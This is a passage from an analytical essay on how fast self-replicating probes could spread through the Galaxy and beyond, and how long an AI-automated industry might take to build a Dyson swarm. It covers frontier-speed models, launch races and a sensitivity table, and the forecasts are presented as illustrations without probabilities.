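| 0.99 | 5 light-years | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50 light-years | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

If copying takes 500 years at each stop, making ships eight times as fast barely speeds up the frontier, while making hops ten times as long makes it eight times faster. With one-year copying, the frontier's speed depends almost entirely on how fast the ships travel. A frontier that advanced in 5-light-year hops at half the speed of light would take 220,000 years to cross 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, with one-year copying, and 10 million years with 500-year copying.

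Doubling times still matter beyond the solar system, because a small seed has to grow before it can launch anything. If a seed needed 30 doublings, its growth would take 30 years at one doubling a year but only 16 months at one every 16 days. The shorter growth time would raise the frontier's speed from 0.125 to 0.44 of the speed of light.

Half the speed of light is a generous assumption. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) notes that a craft as fast as New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto, would take about 100,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. A study of fusion rockets found that they could theoretically reach 0.12 of light speed. Breakthrough Starshot is a proposal to use lasers on Earth to push tiny sails to speeds of up to 0.2 of light speed.

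Copying time hardly matters for expansion between galaxies. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a trip at half light speed takes 5 million years, and a 500-year stop to build copies adds only 0.01%. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, can therefore model a frontier that moves at a constant speed with no copying delay. In that model, frontiers moving at a tenth of light speed would have covered half the universe by now if roughly one galaxy in a million had started one. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, also assume a constant speed. They argue that alien civilisations that expand must do so quickly, since astronomers would probably have noticed the territory of slow ones. This argument doesn't show that fast expansion is technically feasible, and it applies only if such civilisations exist.

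### Why early estimates disagreed

Most of the older work asks why nobody from another star has reached Earth. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that ships flying at a tenth of light speed would cross the Galaxy in about a million years. William Newman and Carl Sagan objected in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978) that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement frontier. They also disputed simulations by Eric Jones, who found it hard to make the frontier move slower than about 10% of the ships' speed. For 5-light-year hops at a tenth of light speed, Jones's figure corresponds to a copying time of 450 years.

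Newman and Sagan treated settlement as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. Their frontier speed, in the version where people emigrate more readily from crowded worlds, is approximately

u ≈ 0.7 × d × √(λp / 6)

where d is the distance between habitable systems, λ the growth rate of the population and p the fraction of it that emigrates each year. With a growth rate of 0.0001 per year, emigration of one person in 100 million and systems about 10 light-years apart, the frontier covers a millionth of a parsec a year. The Voyager spacecraft are faster. Settlers from the nearest civilisation would take some 30 million years to reach the Earth, or 13 billion if their population did not grow at all.

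They called this result insensitive to its inputs because taking a square root reduces the effect of any error. That holds for modest errors, but self-copying machines would change the inputs enormously. Yearly doubling alone would raise the frontier's speed 83-fold, to about 0.025% of light speed. If the machines also sent 1% of their number onward each year, the formula would give 25% of light speed, before allowing for flight time.

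The case for low growth rests on the switch between the two limits. It holds that because exponential growth always outruns the supply of new worlds, a lasting civilisation must learn to restrain itself. But only worlds behind the frontier are full, so machines that land in an empty system can copy themselves at full speed until they have used it up, however slowly the interior grows. Newman and Sagan also assumed expensive ships full of people, and gave launching one 10,000-person space city per century as an example of a very difficult undertaking. A seed of a few hundred tonnes would be far easier to send.

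*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), replaces diffusion with competition. Settlers choose how long to stay in a system, how far to fly and how fast, and whoever lands first keeps the system. Those who stay too long or fly too slowly fall behind, so the settlers at the front eventually use the strategy with the highest average speed. Longer flights mean fewer stops but more losses on the way. At a stable frontier these balance so that, on average, one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. The argument requires many generations and enough variety among settlers for selection to work.

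Interstellar settlement can leave gaps even if its frontier advances quickly. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* describes newer models in which stars drift and settlements eventually die out, leaving unvisited regions between clusters of settled worlds.

### Launching to every target at once

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from the Sun directly to every galaxy they can reach, rather than expanding along a frontier. A swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury powers the launches. The probes that arrive build their own swarm and launch more probes to the surrounding stars. Reaching nearly any accessible star then takes only two or three generations of copying, and almost all the time is spent on travel.

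The difference is large even within the Galaxy. A direct flight at half light speed to a star 75,000 light-years away takes 150,000 years, and three rounds of copying at 500 years each add 1% to that. A frontier that stopped for 500 years every 5 light-years would take more than 7 million years to get there.

Fixed launchers accelerate the probes, so a probe carries fuel only for braking. The table gives four versions. The energy columns show how long a full swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch all the probes, not how long the probes would travel.

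| Braking | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies in reach | Energy for 30-gram replicators | Energy for 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
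| None, slowed by the expansion of the universe | 0.99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The 500-tonne replicator is based on Freitas's probe, but nobody has a design for the 30-gram one. Armstrong and Sandberg argue for it by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns.

The choice of engine and speed matters about as much as the choice of replicator. To stop from speed v, a rocket with exhaust speed w needs a starting mass of

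m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c/w) × artanh(v/c)]

where m₁ is the mass that arrives and c is the speed of light. A fusion rocket, with w at 0.084c, needs about 450,000 times the replicator's mass to stop from 0.8c but only 680 times to stop from 0.5c. If the half-light-speed probes used fusion instead of fission, the swarm would collect the energy for the 30-gram version in about a second and for the 500-tonne version in about six months. The long times in the last column therefore come largely from demanding more speed than the engine suits.

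A small part of the swarm would also be enough for the light probes. With 0.1% of the collectors working, the process would take 250 days instead of six hours.

The fusion version also needs 1.5 billion probes with a total mass of 23 billion tonnes, and sending them all in six hours would mean launching 70,000 a second. Even if a magnetic launcher accelerated the probes at a thousand times Earth's gravity, it would have to be 1.4 billion kilometres long to bring them to half the speed of light. That is about the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or particle beams to avoid needing such a long launcher.

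Dust is a greater concern. At 0.99 of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. The plan is to send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one should get through. The number required rises exponentially with dust density, so if dangerous grains were ten times as common, each galaxy would need hundreds of trillions of probes. Slower probes are much safer, and two per galaxy are enough.

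### When waiting pays

A civilisation with no rivals loses very little by starting late. Suppose it could launch now at speed v₁ or wait d years and launch at a higher speed v₂. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows that waiting gets a probe to a target at distance L sooner if

d < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

with L in light-years and speeds as fractions of light speed. Over a billion light-years, raising the speed from 0.8 to 0.8008 is worth a wait of 1.2 million years. For the nearest star the same improvement is worth less than two days, though going from 0.12 to 0.5 is worth 27 years. *SETI in 2022* reports a related argument by Smith, that the first probe to reach a system may be the most advanced one (*SETI in 2022* (2024)).

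As the universe expands, it keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. At the galaxy density that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a delay of one year loses roughly one galaxy out of about 4 billion. If industry took 3.3 years to double instead of one, it would need an extra century to build a full swarm, and about a hundred galaxies would be lost. Doubling times therefore hardly affect the final extent of settlement, though they make a large difference to dates in this century.

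Hanson finds another reason to wait, which is that while industry at home is growing quickly, resources invested there instead of in an early launch would soon multiply into many more seeds. In his model, settlers following the frontier's strategy leave only once growth at home has started to slow, if the risk of losing a seed stays constant along the way.

Sandberg also finds that stopping helps on very long trips, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched once at half light speed can reach 1.24 billion parsecs. Stopping every billion years to build a new launcher extends that to 2.31 billion parsecs, which puts more than six times as many galaxies within reach. The extra copying time is negligible over such distances.

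### Why early growth matters in a race

Rivals change the calculation. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and want the same targets, and concludes that the one with more resources wins. Suppose a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

v = c × √(1 − f²)

A richer group can send the same number of equally heavy probes with a smaller f, and therefore at a higher speed. The next table applies the formula to a target 100 light-years away, starting with a group that has to use half its mass for probes.

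| Resources | Share made into probes | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Travel time | Time saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.866 | 115.5 years | |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.968 | 103.3 years | 12 years |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.992 | 100.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 1/16 | 0.998 | 100.2 years | 7 months |

If resources double every year, the group arrives earliest by launching after two doublings. If each doubling takes five years, it should launch after only one.

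Small differences in early growth can decide which side is richer. If two groups start out equal and one doubles its resources every 12 months while the other takes 13.2 months, the faster group will have 15 times the resources of the other after 43 years. In a race, that 10% difference could decide who gets nearly everything. Without a rival, it would delay a launch by about four years, on a journey lasting thousands or billions of years.

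The weaker side can send a few very fast probes to the best targets, but a rival that finds out can do the same and still arrive first. Secrecy and an unexpectedly early launch therefore help the weaker side. Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can safely fly. Once both sides reach that limit, extra resources allow more probes but not faster ones, and the result depends partly on whose probes survive.

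Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a system from its first owner, because an owner facing defeat could destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If conquest were possible, arriving first would be worth less, though the side with more resources would presumably still have the advantage.

A poorer group might also overtake a richer one by gathering resources on the way. In one example, the richer group controls 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55 of light speed and would need about 360 years. If it first spreads to nearby stars and then uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years. Gathering for less than 7 years would bring in too few resources, and gathering for more than 40 would give the richer group too long a head start.

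The example leaves out the time needed to turn a new system into launch energy, which Sandberg takes to be about 40 years in the earlier work with Armstrong. With that delay, the poorer group would arrive after 254 years instead of 214 and lose. To win, it would have to put the new systems to use within 26 years, so the outcome again depends on how fast its machines copy themselves. In a race over 2 million light-years, a 40-year delay would make almost no difference, and both groups would do best to gather nearby resources first.

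## Which assumptions change the answer most

The mass launched each year would have to double about 42 times to go from today's level to the most that Mercury could supply for a Dyson swarm. The world put 3,194 tonnes of payloads into orbit in 2025, and machines on Mercury could lift roughly 1.5 × 10^16 tonnes a year before waste heat pushed the planet's surface past 1,000 K. Output cannot grow beyond that point, so the time needed to finish the swarm depends on how much its collectors weigh.

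### The stages in one calculation

Counting from the end of 2026,

total time = D + B + G + C + H

D is the wait until AI can run industry, B is the build-up, in which output doubles twice, and G is the automated growth that follows. C is the time lost while engineers get factories in space to make the last parts still imported from Earth. H is the time spent lifting material at the heat limit.

Learning shortens most of each doubling during G, but a fixed lag remains. If the first doubling takes T, the fixed part is d, and each doubling cuts the rest to a fraction p of what it was, then m doublings take

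G = m × d + (T − d) × (1 − p^m) / (1 − p)

In the middle case, AI can run industry from the end of 2035. Launched mass doubles three times by then and twice more during the build-up, which leaves 37 doublings. With T at one year, d at three months and a learning rate of 8%, G is 18.2 years. The total is 9 + 6.6 + 18.2 + 5 + 22, or about 61 years, so the swarm is finished in the late 2080s.

The last two columns show how many years that date moves when one input takes its slow or fast value and the others stay the same.

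| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast | Shift if slow | Shift if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before automation | 24 years | 9 years | 4 years | +13.5 | −4.5 |
| Doubling time of launched mass until then | 4.8 years | 3 years | 2.2 years | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Build-up years | 8.5 | 6.6 | 3.8 | +1.9 | −2.8 |
| First doubling time after the build-up | 2.2 years | 1 year | 9 months | +14 | −3 |
| Acceleration (learning rate) | 5% | 8% | 15% | +3.8 | −4.0 |
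| Lag that learning cannot shorten | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | +6.3 | −4.2 |
| Closure (years lost) | 20 | 5 | 0 | +15 | −5 |
| Heat limit (years spent at it) | 280 | 22 | 2.8 | +258 | −19 |
| **Total time** | **378 years** | **61 years** | **18 years** | | |

The slow and fast delays are based on Binder's two dates for AGI, 2050 and 2030. The build-up times come from the transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the later doubling times come from the growth rates for an automated economy. The learning rates are those for rockets and satellites, but the middle value is lower because mines and power plants probably improve more slowly. The slow closure value is the length of Metzger and colleagues' lunar programme. The other two closure values and all three lags are round guesses. The heat values come from the calculation for taking Mercury apart, with collectors weighing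 100 grams, 7.9 grams and 1 gram per square metre.

The three totals are illustrations, with no probabilities attached. They also hold space hardware's share of the economy constant once automation begins.

### Large and small shifts

The weight of the collectors matters most. In the slow case, almost three-quarters of the 378 years are spent lifting material as fast as the heat limit allows. Taking the material from the asteroid belt instead would not solve this, because a full swarm at 100 grams per square metre would weigh about 1.75 times as much as the whole belt.

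The heat limit delays finishing the swarm much more than starting to use it. In the middle case, a thousandth of the collectors would be in place after about 38 years, before machines on Mercury reached that limit.

The lag and the collectors' weight both affect the answer, although Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as new collectors can power the production of more. Their argument does hold for the starting size.

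Unlike the other inputs, incomplete closure could prevent the project from ever finishing. Suppose industry on Earth stops growing after 13 doublings, when it needs all the sunlight that reaches the planet. If launches have grown at the same pace, rockets then carry about 200 million tonnes a year. A space industry that still imports 5% of its mass could add at most 4 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate even the lightest swarm would take 10 million years. The table therefore includes only cases where engineers eventually achieve full closure, and varies how long they take.

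Whether there is any learning matters more than the exact learning rate. Removing learning would add 19 years to the middle case, while raising the rate from 8% to 15% would cut only four.

### Why the starting level matters so little

If output doubles at a steady pace, the length of the growth phase is proportional to the doubling time, so a tenfold error in the doubling time causes a tenfold error in the length. A tenfold error in the starting level adds or removes only about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That is about ten years if output doubles every three years, or a little over three months if it doubles monthly.

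For example, the source notes for a video by Kurzgesagt, a science education channel, give about 60 doublings for the growth from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm. They suggest that the swarm could be finished within a decade if collectors take a month to build. The number of doublings is closer to 55, but at one a month the difference is only five months.

Acceleration makes the starting level matter even less, because a higher starting level removes the last doublings, which are the fastest. In the middle case these take about three and a half months each, so a tenfold error in today's launched mass would move the swarm's date by about a year. In the slow case, the same error would move it by two and a half years.

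Present data matter far more for nearer targets. Without automation, SpaceX's proposed million satellites would be delayed by about 45 years if growth slowed from its 2019–2025 pace to its early 2026 pace. The same slowdown before 2035 would delay the middle-case swarm by 11 months and the slow-case swarm by about seven years, because in the slow case launches would follow that pace until 2050.

Better launch statistics are therefore useful for forecasts of the next decade and for any forecast in which automation comes late. For forecasts of the swarm, it would be more useful to learn whether a collector weighing a few grams per square metre can work.

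### Savings and delays that overlap

It is easy to count better production methods twice, once directly and once as part of learning. An experience curve already includes many improvements in management and equipment, because these are among the reasons costs fall as production grows. If better methods shortened the first automated doubling from a year to six months, and learning continued at 8%, G would fall from 18.2 years to 12.2. But if experience would have led factories to the same methods anyway, some or all of that six-year gain is counted twice.

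The fast case avoids most of this problem by starting at nine months, the figure *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds after removing offices and services for human workers. Robots don't need offices, regardless of how much experience they have. Binder similarly leaves out the separate estimate of savings from cheap labour when combining production methods from different decades, because the older methods already include those savings.

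Lags can also be counted twice. A factory that takes two years to build ties up its owners' money, and the official capital figures already include that cost at ordinary interest rates. At 5% interest, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore adds only the extra cost of waiting in a fast-growing economy. In the formula for G, T likewise already includes the lag.

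Adjustments for energy can also overlap. In Binder's summary figures, a doubling of mining costs covers both poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels to a more expensive renewable grid. A forecaster who starts from those figures and then lowers growth again to account for solar power counts the switch twice.

Some of the build-up may also happen before AGI if AGI takes a long time to arrive. If companies spend the 2030s and 2040s building robots and machine tools, the automated economy will start with more of what it needs, and the slow case's estimate of 8.5 years will be too long.

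### Whether present output is the right place to start

Rocket output could stay nearly flat for years after automation and then rise very quickly, even if the goal were to build as many rockets as possible. Binder's transition model relies on the turnpike theorem, a result from growth economics. According to the theorem, the fastest way to produce a large amount of almost anything over a long enough period is to expand the industries that grow fastest together, then switch to the desired product near the end. A planner who wanted rockets would start by expanding machine tools, metals and construction.

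If the whole economy could be redirected to space hardware, its size would be a better starting point than the mass launched to orbit. Rockets and satellites make up about 0.024% of world output by value, so redirecting everything to them would be equal to 12 doublings of their output. This would save 36 years if every doubling took three years, but less than four years in the middle case, where it removes the shortest doublings.

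Extrapolation has a deeper problem with hardware that nobody has built yet, such as Dyson collectors and self-copying lunar factories. Doubling zero gives zero, so somebody has to design and test the first units, and data on present launches can't show how long that will take.

### The case for engineering studies

JS Denain and Anson Ho argued in a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI that researchers should study this directly. The essay gives their own views, not necessarily the institute's. They were responding to forecasts such as Ajeya Cotra's, that a civilisation of AI agents could develop spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. They are less sure that a huge supply of expert workers would be enough to develop technologies like these spacecraft.

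In Denain and Ho's method, a researcher defines one technology precisely, states what the AI can do, and estimates how long the AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use. The researcher then varies the assumptions about the AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machinery they control, to see how the answer changes. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar grid in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

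They prefer this to forecasts of total output because even a hundredfold rise in GDP might not show whether anyone had reached the stars. They also think comparisons with fast-breeding animals are weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines.

The length of tests in space can matter much more than how fast the AI works. Suppose people would need 20 years to develop a lightweight collector, with 15 years of design and analysis and five years of tests in space. If AI did the design and analysis 100 times as fast but the tests still took five years, the total would fall to a little over five years. AI that worked 1,000 times as fast would save only seven more weeks.

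Denain and Ho cite two successes in reply to some critics who say that the future is too uncertain for such studies, or that they never work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before it happened.

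Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point and that the full record, with its failures, might look much worse. The examples also show only that theory can identify what is possible, while a forecaster needs to know when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that liquid fuel could work and gunpowder could not, but nobody could have used it to predict that a rocket would reach space in 1944.

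Another objection is that people can't model a mind far more capable than their own. Denain and Ho reply that they don't have to, because if a study showed that a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the study instead found that expert-level AIs would fail, we could infer little about more capable ones, but we would still learn which ability the forecast depended on.

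The objections are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but they apply at least as strongly to extending a launch trend through 42 doublings. Further studies could address collector weight, closure and lag, which change the middle case by years or decades.

### Politics and demand

Governments could affect most of the inputs in the table. A ten-year ban on automated factories would delay the middle-case swarm by about nine years rather than ten, because launches would keep growing during the ban. Slow permits would have less effect than one might expect. By Binder's figures, raising the average lag for buildings from six months to two years (equivalent to about four years of construction) lengthens the economy's doubling time from 13 months to 17. The summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder similarly describes roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

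Political instability could slow growth more, by making people less willing to invest. In the standard model of saving that Binder uses, an economy that could grow at λ by reinvesting everything actually grows at

(λ − ρ) / η

where ρ measures how heavily people discount the future and η how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Binder's results fit values of about 0.1 and 1.5. If fear of war or disaster raised ρ to 0.3, an economy capable of 0.59 per year would grow at 0.19 and take 3.6 years to double. Starting from that doubling time would add about 30 years to the middle case. An arms race could have the opposite effect, since rival governments would reinvest as much as possible.

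Demand might also run out. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and argued that output can't grow faster than human wants as long as people stay in control. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. If demand then grew by 3% a year, the remaining doublings would take about 900 years.

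Another reader replied that military and ideological competition has no natural limit. The first reader accepted that such projects could absorb any amount of output, but saw them as special cases rather than a normal continuation of today's economy. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the middle case, which requires demand to keep growing for six decades.

A minority could be enough to start a huge project. Armstrong and Sandberg note that ever smaller groups can do so alone as a civilisation's energy supply grows. A group with a thousandth of the world's resources is only about ten doublings behind the world as a whole. If both doubled every year and nobody stopped the group, it would reach any given level of output about ten years after the world did.

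Competition makes restraint harder to maintain, as Moorhouse's summary also argues. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry. If so, a country that developed AGI first and then automated slowly might not determine how fast industry grows worldwide.

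For the first few decades, political choices and demand probably matter more than physical limits. Lags and heat set a minimum time for the work, but people could choose to delay it indefinitely.
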